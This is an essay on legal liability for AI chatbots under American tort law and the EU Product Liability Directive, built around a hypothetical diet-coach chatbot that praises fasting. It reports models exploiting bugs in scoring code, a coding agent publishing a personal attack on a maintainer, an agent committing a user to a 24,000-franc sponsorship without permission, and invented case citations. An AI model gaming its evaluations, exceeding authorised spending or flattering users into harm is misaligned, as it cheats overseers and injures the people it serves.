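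The first company, Breakout, has bought a car service that passengers choose because it is safer than the buses. It finds that occasional bus crashes increase its profits, and hopes for them. At the second, Flakeout, researchers say they may have found a way to replace the brakes at no cost, but the board refuses to listen to them. Neither company is trying to avoid injuries, though the odds of a crash are the same as they would be at a conscientious company with the same brakes.

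The existing grades cover these two companies better than the example suggests. Breakout wants the crashes, so it intends them under the Restatement's purpose test, and the limit on substantial certainty does not apply to that test. Flakeout's refusal to even hear about a free fix looks like the indifference that section 2 describes, provided that the fix would have worked. The refusal also fits a rival theory of culpability that Antill compares with the Code's grades. Under that theory, blame depends on how well people respond to reasons. Flakeout may know no more about the danger than a conscientious company does, but it doesn't respond to what it knows. Helmreich and Pritchard are more concerned with the many companies in between, which neither want injuries nor ignore them completely, but may accept them too easily.

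Helmreich and Pritchard argue against the view, which an economist might hold, that care simply means striking the right balance between costs and injuries, whatever the company privately hopes. They describe a train driver who calculates that he will hit fewer people overall if he naps for ten minutes on the emptiest stretch of track. Even if he is right, they say, he is negligent towards anyone he runs over while asleep. They also cite a 1962 federal appeals case in which a ship's captain learned that a seaman was missing, probably overboard, and kept to his course. The captain breached his duty by not searching, although there was no reasonable means of saving the man.

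The train driver and the captain lacked what Helmreich and Pritchard call the "effortful stance". People in this stance either reasonably expect not to harm anyone or are taking steps to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. A careful lorry driver will probably injure someone over a long career, but he can reasonably expect not to do so today, and he brakes when a pedestrian steps out. The head office of a haulage company is in a harder position, because it expects injuries from the start and cannot intervene when one is about to happen.

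Helmreich and Pritchard's solution is to measure risk by how much would have to go wrong before the harm occurred, which they call modal risk, rather than by how often the harm occurs. Breakout could fit brakes that fail in half as many kinds of weather, or install a system that detects the dangerous weather and stops the bus safely. Both might leave the same number of crashes. But the company would still expect crashes in some weather with the improved brakes, whereas with the detection system a crash would happen only if something malfunctioned, and people would ask what went wrong.

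The company must also keep up this effort. Once a safeguard is known to fail at a regular rate, its failures are no longer surprising and the company has to revise it. The company also cannot call a harm surprising if it refused to look for it, because its measures must be reasonable as well as sincere.

Philosophers proposed this standard, but courts do not apply it, and it fits trained models awkwardly. A chatbot developer could lower the rate of dangerous answers through further training, or add a separate system that recognises a user in danger and stops the conversation. The separate system resembles Breakout's warning system, but it is usually a trained model too, and competent developers measure how often it misses. Under Helmreich and Pritchard's standard, those regular misses would make the remaining harm unsurprising again. The developer would then have to keep revising the safeguard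 as long as it sold the product. That may be a reasonable duty, but it gives a court no clear point at which the developer has done enough.

Helmreich and Pritchard accept that reducing the odds of harm may sometimes prevent more injuries than lowering modal risk, and they do not claim that lowering modal risk is always morally best. They are also more lenient in their drug example than in their general argument. They say a company may be permitted to sell a painkiller that will kill a tiny but predictable proportion of patients, because the benefits justify the harm, not because the company is trying to prevent it.

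### OpenAI's 0.15 percent

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies roughly 1.2 million people a week.

That figure counts users at risk, not injuries that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been considering suicide without it, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The same person can also be counted in several weeks, so multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. Estimating injuries requires knowing how often the chatbot made things worse. If it seriously harmed one in 100,000 of these users, a hypothetical rate, that would be 12 people a week.

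Even if OpenAI knew such a rate, the Restatement's comments would probably keep that knowledge from counting as intent, since 1.2 million people around the world are not a small class in a localised area. The estimate is much better evidence of foreseeability. After publishing it, OpenAI could hardly argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen suicidal users. But publishing the estimate does not establish what the company knew earlier, so someone suing over a death in, say, 2024 would need its internal records from that time.

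The estimate does not prove conscious disregard either. A claimant would have to show that senior people knew ChatGPT was responding dangerously to some of these users and deliberately left out a precaution. OpenAI published the figure while announcing changes meant to improve those responses. That is some evidence that it was trying, but not that it had tried hard enough or soon enough.

The victims' anonymity may also matter less for a chatbot than for a railway. A railway does not know who will step onto the line next year, while a chatbot company may be able to detect a dangerous conversation as it happens. If an employee reads the conversation, the company knows about a particular person, although it will rarely be substantially certain of what that person will do. If only an automated system has flagged it, a court would have to decide whether the company "knew" about it.

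Having many users probably supports a finding of recklessness more than a finding of intent. Section 2 compares the burden of a precaution with the size of the risk. The total risk grows with the number of users, while the engineering cost of a filter may hardly change. A safeguard that would bankrupt a start-up with a thousand customers can be a trivial expense for a company with 1.2 million users at risk each week. Other burdens grow with the number of users, such as false alarms that cut off people who only wanted to talk. A company that left out a filter because of such burdens would need to show that it had weighed them.

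## Can a developer be liable without being at fault?

In the innocent version of the diet-coach story, the woman who collapsed gets no compensation under negligence law. She might still have a product liability claim, which in principle depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company was careless.

American courts developed this form of strict liability for factory goods. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, it arose in the mid-20th century, when mass production let a faulty product hurt far more people and buyers could no longer understand how products were made. In 1965 the American Law Institute gave the rule a standard wording in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Commercial sellers must pay for physical harm caused by a product they sold in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the seller "has exercised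 all possible care". Most states adopted the rule. Few people who talk to a chatbot could work out what its training rewarded, so the original reasoning applies fairly well to AI systems.

### Where a wrong objective fits

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful its maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of that design makes it "not reasonably safe". It has a warning defect when the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

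A manufacturing defect affects one unit or batch, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, while design and warning defects affect every unit on the market. A wrong objective looks like a design defect, because the coach's developer chose to train it on users' ratings and every customer gets the same model. A manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy of the model on one group of servers. The developer could also have warned people that the coach sometimes praises unhealthy habits, but under the Restatement's comments, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. Someone with an eating disorder may also be the customer least likely to heed the warning.

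Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify. Suppose the developer's written plan said that the coach must never encourage anyone to skip meals, the training rewarded the coach for following that rule, and the coach still learned to praise fasting. The injured woman's lawyer would want to call this a manufacturing defect, because the coach departed from its intended design. Her client would then not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable or that a better design existed.

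The developer would answer that the training ran as planned and every copy matches the model it approved for release. It would say the failure was in the method of producing the behaviour, which is part of the design. The Restatement's comments support this answer because they describe a manufacturing defect as a "physical departure" from the intended design.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas case in CALI's collection, shows why it matters whether a defect is classified as a manufacturing or a design defect. A driver said that the rear axle of his nearly new truck had come loose and caused a crash, while Ford said that the crash had knocked the axle loose. Jurors found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not say that the truck must have deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output".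 Without that instruction, jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative. If every unwanted answer from a chatbot counted as a deviation from planned output, people suing AI companies would rarely have to prove that a safer alternative existed.

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) compares AI safety measures with airbags. An engineer specifies the physical triggers that set off an airbag, so an airbag that meets the specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. AI developers tend to write safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content". Any harm that gets past the filter then departs from what the developer intended, and under the Third Restatement's definition the developer is strictly liable for it, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls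 this a "perfection tax". A developer who wrote a rule against praising fasting would be strictly liable when the rule failed, while a rival who wrote no rule would not be. This is a good reason for courts to treat misgeneralisation as a question of design.

If an engineer mistakenly types a minus sign instead of a plus in the reward formula, the error seems closer to a manufacturing defect than a design defect. It affects every copy of the model, as a design defect would, but nobody designed the formula that way, and the developer's own plan shows what it should have been.

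### Two tests for a bad design

Most American courts judge designs by a risk-utility test. Jurors compare the expected harm that an alternative design would have prevented with the burden of adopting it, including any added expense or loss of usefulness. Leaving the alternative out is unreasonable when the burden is smaller than the expected harm.

Suppose the coach puts ten users a year in hospital, at an average loss of $50,000 each, and a filter would have prevented eight of these cases. *H* is then $400,000. The filter costs $10,000 a year to maintain and interrupts 40,000 harmless conversations, many of them with people fasting for Ramadan or before a blood test. If each interruption costs a user the equivalent of a dollar, *B* is $50,000, which is less than *H*, so the coach is defective without the filter. Paying dietitians to rate every training answer might cost $3 million and prevent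 one more case, so the coach would not be defective without their ratings.

The alternative design can be a filter rather than a better objective. A developer may truthfully say that nobody knows how to write "good for the user's health" as a reward, and still lose because it could have added a filter to the system trained on the imperfect one. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives filters trained on hostile inputs as an example of a feasible, less risky design whose availability is evidence of a defect. The injured woman will find it hard to get the figures she needs, because only the developer knows how often the coach praises fasting and how often the filter would have interrupted a harmless conversation.

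Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors decide whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The woman would probably win, since hardly anyone expects a diet coach to congratulate a customer for starving. She would not need to present an alternative design or have an expert estimate its cost. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a suicide, make this kind of claim about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

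The test works less well for subtle failures. If the coach recommended slightly too little iron, jurors would have no ordinary expectation to judge it by. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, the reporters who drafted the Third Restatement, reject consumer expectations as a workable test on its own. They argue that requiring an alternative design was already the majority position in American courts. Geistfeld prefers the older test because adequately warned consumers don't expect perfection. Under that test, a developer with a good but fallible filter would not be liable for every failure.

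The test depends on the state, and Florida and California, the two states with prominent chatbot cases, depart from the Third Restatement. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design and kept the consumer expectations test. California uses both that test and one that weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under the second test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps claimants who cannot see the company's data.

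### How strict is "strict"?

Product liability and negligence law lead to the same result in all six versions of the diet-coach story. The filter took an afternoon to switch on, so an easy alternative design existed in every version. In the innocent version, the risk was not foreseeable, so under the Third Restatement the coach had no design defect and the woman again gets nothing. In the other five, the risk was foreseeable, so the coach was defective, but the developer was also negligent or worse.

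Section 402A applies even when the seller has taken "all possible care", but the 1998 design rule depends on whether the risks were foreseeable, whether there was a reasonable alternative design and whether the product was reasonably safe, all of which also matter in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the risk-utility test is quite close in content to negligence. He thinks even the stricter rules, on manufacturing defects and consumer expectations, mostly treat a strong suspicion of carelessness as conclusive.

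Liability without fault is still possible in some cases. The Third Restatement's rule covers everyone in the chain of sale, so a clinic that sold the coach under its own name could be liable for a design it could not check, although many states protect innocent retailers by statute. In a state that uses the consumer expectations test, the woman in the innocent version might win, because jurors would consider how the coach behaved and not what its developer could have foreseen.

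### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules apply only if the chatbot is a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida considered that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her son, Sewell, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service.

Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but may treat the thing that delivers them as one. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app distracted him. The app was a product for that claim because the alleged flaw was in the app, not in any idea it expressed.

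She then divided the mother's complaints in the same way. She classed the characters' sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints were the missing age checks, the lack of any way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

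A misspecified objective falls on both sides of that line, because rewarding a model for users' approval is a design choice, but it hurts people only through the words the model then produces. Conway's reasoning favours the claimant. She accepted that conversations might have done the harm but still let the design claims proceed, reasoning that the conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A company could object that everything a chatbot writes results from its design, so under this reasoning the exception for words would never apply.

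Conway also let the mother sue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had substantially helped to build its models into the app. A developer that supplies a model for someone else's product may therefore face a defect claim of its own. But Conway was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so she had to assume the allegations were true.

Other judges have looked at software one function at a time. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), a federal judge handling social media claims in 2023 rejected an "all or nothing" approach and found a tangible equivalent for every function she analysed. Another federal court later used a similar method for safety features in Uber's app. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court decision that Lyft's app is a product, but also a 2023 ruling by a California state judge that social media platforms are not.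 The California judge still allowed negligence claims against the platforms. Ramakrishnan regards the question as unsettled. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to platform features, describes the courts as "at a crossroads".

California's answer matters a good deal for OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy signed the coordination order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order brought together twelve suits, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both orders were procedural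 and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, partly on the ground that strict product liability does not apply to ChatGPT. If OpenAI is right, claimants could still allege negligence, but they could not use the consumer-expectations test or, in California, the rule that makes the company justify its design.

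### The European answer

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, and the preamble mentions AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

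Information is still not a product, so European judges may face a version of the problem in *Garcia*. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company selling a diet coach would surely cite that case. The woman would answer that she is complaining about software that its developer trained to flatter her, not about a misprint.

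Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is close to the consumer-expectations test, and claimants do not have to prove an alternative design. Judges must also consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as bodily injury.

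The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with the evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, perhaps with transcripts, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If proving a defect or a causal link is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she need only show that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

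The presumption about obvious malfunctions may help claimants less than it seems to, because a model trained on the wrong objective is doing what its training rewarded, and the developer could deny that it malfunctioned. The presumption for complex technology suits such a model better.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That standard is objective, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company knew. Researchers have published evidence of how training on approval goes wrong, so the coach's developer would struggle to prove that this defect was undiscoverable. In Europe, then, the woman in the innocent version has a fair chance of compensation from the developer, even though a court wouldn't call it careless.

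The defence is also narrower for software that a company keeps under its control, because knowledge that emerges while the company has control counts, as well as knowledge on the day of release. The developer also cannot argue that the defect appeared only after release if it came from the developer's own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This is a considerable burden for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and changes it every few weeks.

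The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. National laws may differ even when they are passed on time, because governments may keep rules like those of Finland and Luxembourg, which did not allow the undiscoverable-defect defence under the 1985 directive. Products already on the market before the changeover stay under the older law.

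### Should liability be stricter?

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants American courts to hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable because he thinks negligence law will let careless ones escape liability. Suppose the coach's developer carelessly skipped a round of testing. Under negligence law, the woman must prove that the skipped tests would have revealed the praise for fasting and led the developer to fix it or hold back the release. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make this impossible to prove. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the coach caused her injury.

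Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts already relax the rules when proof is this difficult. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, many judges presume that the injured person would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, jurors may find that the negligence caused it. This answers much of Weil's point, but claimants still depend on how generous a particular judge is.

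Ramakrishnan's own objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm their products cause, though they don't collect all the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to society, earns its developer $10 million, and causes $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and withdraw the model, even though society as a whole would be better off with it. Under negligence law, the developer wouldn't be liable for that harm, so the model would stay on sale. But the people injured would bear the $20 million, and they may well object to paying for everyone else's benefit.

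He is open to a narrower strict liability rule for behaviour so alarming that it strongly suggests negligence, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's plainly psychotic delusions. But he thinks changing negligence law to let such cases reach a jury without further proof of carelessness could provide most of the advantages. He also warns that product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so if a thief steals a badly guarded model and kills people with it, the victims have to rely on negligence law.

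In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm. They are less worried than Weil about opacity, because jurors can judge whether a company's conduct or design was reasonable without reconstructing how a model reached its answer. Applying several rules creates a problem, though, because the same general-purpose model may write code, give medical advice and keep a lonely person company in one afternoon, and lawyers will dispute which use caused the harm.

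In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) thinks legislators should mostly leave the matter alone. He argues that general tort and contract law can already handle AI, and that rules for a particular technology go out of date and tend to favour the large companies that help write them.

The American Law Institute is working on its own principles. Its council approved the project in October 2024, with lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the participants, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's two reporters, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, both oppose general strict liability, Geistfeld partly because he expects it to make compensation through insurance much more expensive. Their opposition suggests that the drafts may lean against it too, although the reporters do not decide alone. The project covers bodily injury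 and property damage, as the institute explains on its blog, so it would not cover a chatbot user who suffered only psychological harm.

Congress could act before the institute does. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and remains a proposal. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but jurors would still have to decide whether a particular objective made the chatbot defective.

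## When was the gap foreseeable, and how much care was due?

A company isn't negligent for failing to prevent a harm that no reasonable company would have anticipated. The diet coach's developer can defend itself by arguing either that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the harm was foreseeable but too unlikely, or too expensive to prevent, to justify doing more.

Foreseeability comes up at three points in an American negligence case (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Jurors then decide whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the injury was closely enough related to the risk, which lawyers call proximate cause. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states still do. In most states, therefore, a judge who finds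 the injury too unforeseeable can end the case before any juror considers what the defendant did.

### The exact mechanism or the general kind of harm

Whether an injury counts as foreseeable can depend on which description of it the court accepts. A lawyer can make almost any injury look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that the coach would praise this woman's willpower on the third day of her fast, in reply to a message about her sister's wedding. But if the description is vague enough, almost any injury looks foreseeable, since everyone knows that a chatbot may hurt someone.

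The best-known decisions on this point concern an oil spill in Sydney harbour in 1951. Engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil overflow. It drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and did great damage. The wharf's owners sued the company chartering the ship. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also clogged the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable but trivial.

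Under an English precedent from 1921, that trivial damage would have been enough to make the charterer liable for the fire. In that case, stevedores let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court held that the careless party had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from Australia at the time, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). It held that damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Fire was a different kind of damage from clogged slipways, so the charterer was not liable in negligence for the fire.

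In 1966 the same court reached the opposite result about the same fire, in a suit by the owner of two ships that had been under repair at the wharf. This time the trial judge had found that officers of the ship that leaked the oil would have thought it very difficult, but not impossible, to ignite on water. The Privy Council held that a reasonable chief engineer would have known there was a real risk of fire. Although the risk was small, a fire could be disastrous and stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so the engineer had no excuse for ignoring the risk.

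The evidence differed between the two cases. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own welders had been working near the oil, and in New South Wales at that time, a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. Two courts could likewise disagree about the same AI model if only one claimant's lawyers obtained the developer's test results.

American courts are not bound by either decision, but many use a similar test. According to Abungu, they ask at the last stage whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". They are even less demanding about breach. Abungu cites law professor Jonathan Cardi's example of two equally drunk friends who drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed people to the same range of dangers.

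On this approach, the coach's developer had to foresee that the coach might encourage someone to eat dangerously little, but not the specific conversation about the wedding. If the coach had instead revealed the woman's address to a violent former husband, the developer could fairly say that this was a different kind of harm, and that tests for bad dietary advice would not have detected it.

### Are alignment failures foreseeable as a class?

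The law professor Anat Lior would describe the risk more broadly. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she separates alignment failures, in which a system's goals differ from those people gave it, from malfunctions and misuse. She concedes that a particular alignment failure is extremely hard to foresee. But she thinks courts should treat the whole class as foreseeable, because experts constantly warn about such failures and companies that know of the problem sell their systems anyway. Otherwise, she argues, companies will say that the alignment problem prevents anyone from being liable.

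The doctrine allows this because, as Lior points out, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. Abungu reaches a similar conclusion about duty. He would have judges accept as a general matter that autonomous AI agents can injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, while jurors would examine the particular facts when considering breach and proximate cause. His proposal covers only physical and psychological injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight.

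In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but replies that it does not show how to divide the fault among the people involved. In one of Yao's examples, reported in March 2026, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not afford it and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

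Anyone in the business could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have made the agent ask before spending money, or whether the user should have set a limit before going to bed. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and expects developers to build agents that check their constraints and keep such logs.

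Yao's reply limits Lior's argument more than it refutes it. Lior is right that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because it failed to predict the exact conversation. But if "alignment failure" were always a specific enough description, almost any harm would count as foreseeable. Lior's most extreme example is the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips consumes the earth's resources, which would not help anyone test a diet coach. A sensible description of the risk is specific enough to suggest a precaution. A developer can work out whom to include in its tests from "encouraging people with eating disorders to fast", but not from "misalignment".

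### What had the developer been told?

Claimants usually prove foreseeability by showing that a company had notice, meaning information that should have alerted it to the danger. Notice is stronger when it concerns the same product, behaviour and kind of injury.

Published research is usually the weakest kind of evidence that the gap was foreseeable, because it concerns other people's systems. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of examples of what she called specification gaming, which largely overlaps with reward hacking. By 2020 the list had about 60 examples, including the boat race. In another, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

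Most of those early examples came from games and simulations, and a chatbot developer in 2018 could reasonably have said that they showed little about conversations with vulnerable people. But the examples did show that systems exploit badly chosen measures, so no competent developer could later claim not to have heard of the problem.

Later evidence concerns systems much more like the ones on sale. In June 2025 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the tasks it had set them. According to Yao, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. By then researchers had also published the experiment on training with evaluators' approval that Bengio and colleagues cite. Published warnings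 of the general fault were therefore available to a developer training a diet coach on users' ratings in 2026, though perhaps none that the coach would praise fasting.

Once a failure is widely publicised, ignorance of it can also stop being a believable excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court punished two New York lawyers for a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known that a chatbot could do this. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes how professional guidance has weakened that defence since 2024. The American Bar Association and authorities in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have all told lawyers to understand the limits of such tools before using them for clients.

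Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is foreseeable because it has a calculable cause. They use a deliberately simplified model of one attention head, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words. In their simulated brief, the model produces six pieces of sound legal analysis and then an invented case, which illustrates why checking only the first few citations is risky. But they chose the model's numerical values themselves, and a lawyer cannot use it to predict when ChatGPT will invent a case. The repeated public warnings are much better evidence of foreseeability than the mechanism.

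A company's own tests give stronger notice, because they concern the model it is about to sell. How much they prove depends on what the testers found and who saw it. One odd transcript among thousands may mean little. But if the coach praised fasting in two of every 10,000 test conversations, and the company expected a million similar conversations a week, it could have predicted 200 such answers a week.

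The company's own earlier incidents usually give it the strongest notice. After the first customer has gone to hospital, the developer can no longer assume that its other safeguards will catch the problem or that users will ignore the advice. Each later decision to keep selling the coach unchanged is made with more knowledge than the last. American courts generally require earlier incidents to be substantially similar before a claimant can use them to prove notice, so complaints about a wrong calorie count would not help. A clear test result may be stronger evidence than an old, vague complaint.

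A developer that did no testing has less notice of this kind, but it is still responsible for what a reasonable developer would have found.

### "Nobody can predict what the model will do"

Developers may respond that trained models are inherently unpredictable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this argument its standard form in 2004, according to Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. But if a machine learns to act in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and perhaps nobody is responsible. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm.

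Abungu objects that developers choose the unpredictability. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that beans and water go in and coffee comes out, but ignores where the water comes from. AI developers choose large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models that people can inspect. When developers use reinforcement learning, they set a reward and deliberately leave the model to find its own strategy. Abungu thinks it would be unjust for them to avoid liability by citing unpredictability that resulted from their own decisions.

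He considers the reply that AI companies spend a good deal on research into how their models work. He answers that this research is mostly an attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. A harder objection is that nobody knows how to build a useful chatbot from simple, transparent models. For many products, the choice is between an unpredictable system and no system.

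Even so, developers choose where to sell such a system and what to let it do. Rane (2026) emphasises in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that they also know about the unpredictability in advance, while their customers may not. The owner of a dog that bites strangers has reason to muzzle it because the owner cannot predict whom it will bite next. Similarly, a developer that cannot predict a model's answers has more reason to test it widely, limit its uses and watch what it does after release.

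Rane proposes that courts and regulators presume that AI systems are unpredictable and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously hurt people. A company could rebut those presumptions by publishing analyses of the model's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a representative sample of its actual uses, and making the data and code available for checking. This would be a heavy burden for a small developer. But Rane identifies the right evidence, because a company that has looked hard for a problem can much more credibly say that nobody could have found it.

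The defence should succeed when the kind of harm was new to the field and reasonable testing would have missed it. Suppose the coach's developer had simulated 50,000 conversations, including many with people who had eating disorders, and found no problems. After release, an unusual mixture of two languages led the coach to recommend a poisonous plant as a vegetable. If no researcher or company had reported anything similar, the developer could honestly say it had not foreseen the first poisoning, though it could not say this about a second.

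California has limited the argument by statute. AB 316, as Yao describes it, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a complete defence, but defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation. The developer in the poisonous-plant case could therefore make its argument, but would have to base it on what people knew and what testing could have found.

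### Judging the risk after the harm

Jurors have to judge foreseeability after they know what happened. The Privy Council remarked in the first *Wagon Mound* case that "after the event even a fool is wise." People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator could raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to block the river and cause a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

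One group heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, after the city had decided against hiring one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the planning group, 6 of 25 people (24 percent) would have hired the operator, while 15 of 26 in the trial group (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

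In a third group, the judge warned participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events might have turned out. This made almost no difference, and 14 of the 25 people (56 percent) still found the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the instruction may have failed because participants didn't have to write down the alternatives, whereas those in more successful experiments did.

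The participants were students who decided alone, and Kamin and Rachlinski gave them no instructions about the burden of proof. A planning meeting also differs from a trial, where people may be looking for someone to blame. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hindsight affects such judgements, but not that it would more than double the number of real verdicts against AI companies.

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, considers a "pre-jury instruction" a promising remedy for hindsight bias. Giving the decision to judges may not help much, because the experiment in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found the same bias among professional judges in a criminal negligence case.

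In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999), the legal scholar Richard Lempert warned against making too much of such findings. He examined a study in which Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi asked people about trains crossing a dangerous stretch of track. Some people judged the risk before any accident, while others had learned that a train had derailed and spilled detergent into a river, devastating a fish hatchery. In the first group, 33 percent judged against the railway, compared with 67 percent in the second. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges, not juries, should set punitive damages. Exxon, which was facing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had helped to pay for the research, though Lempert thought it deserved an answer on its merits.

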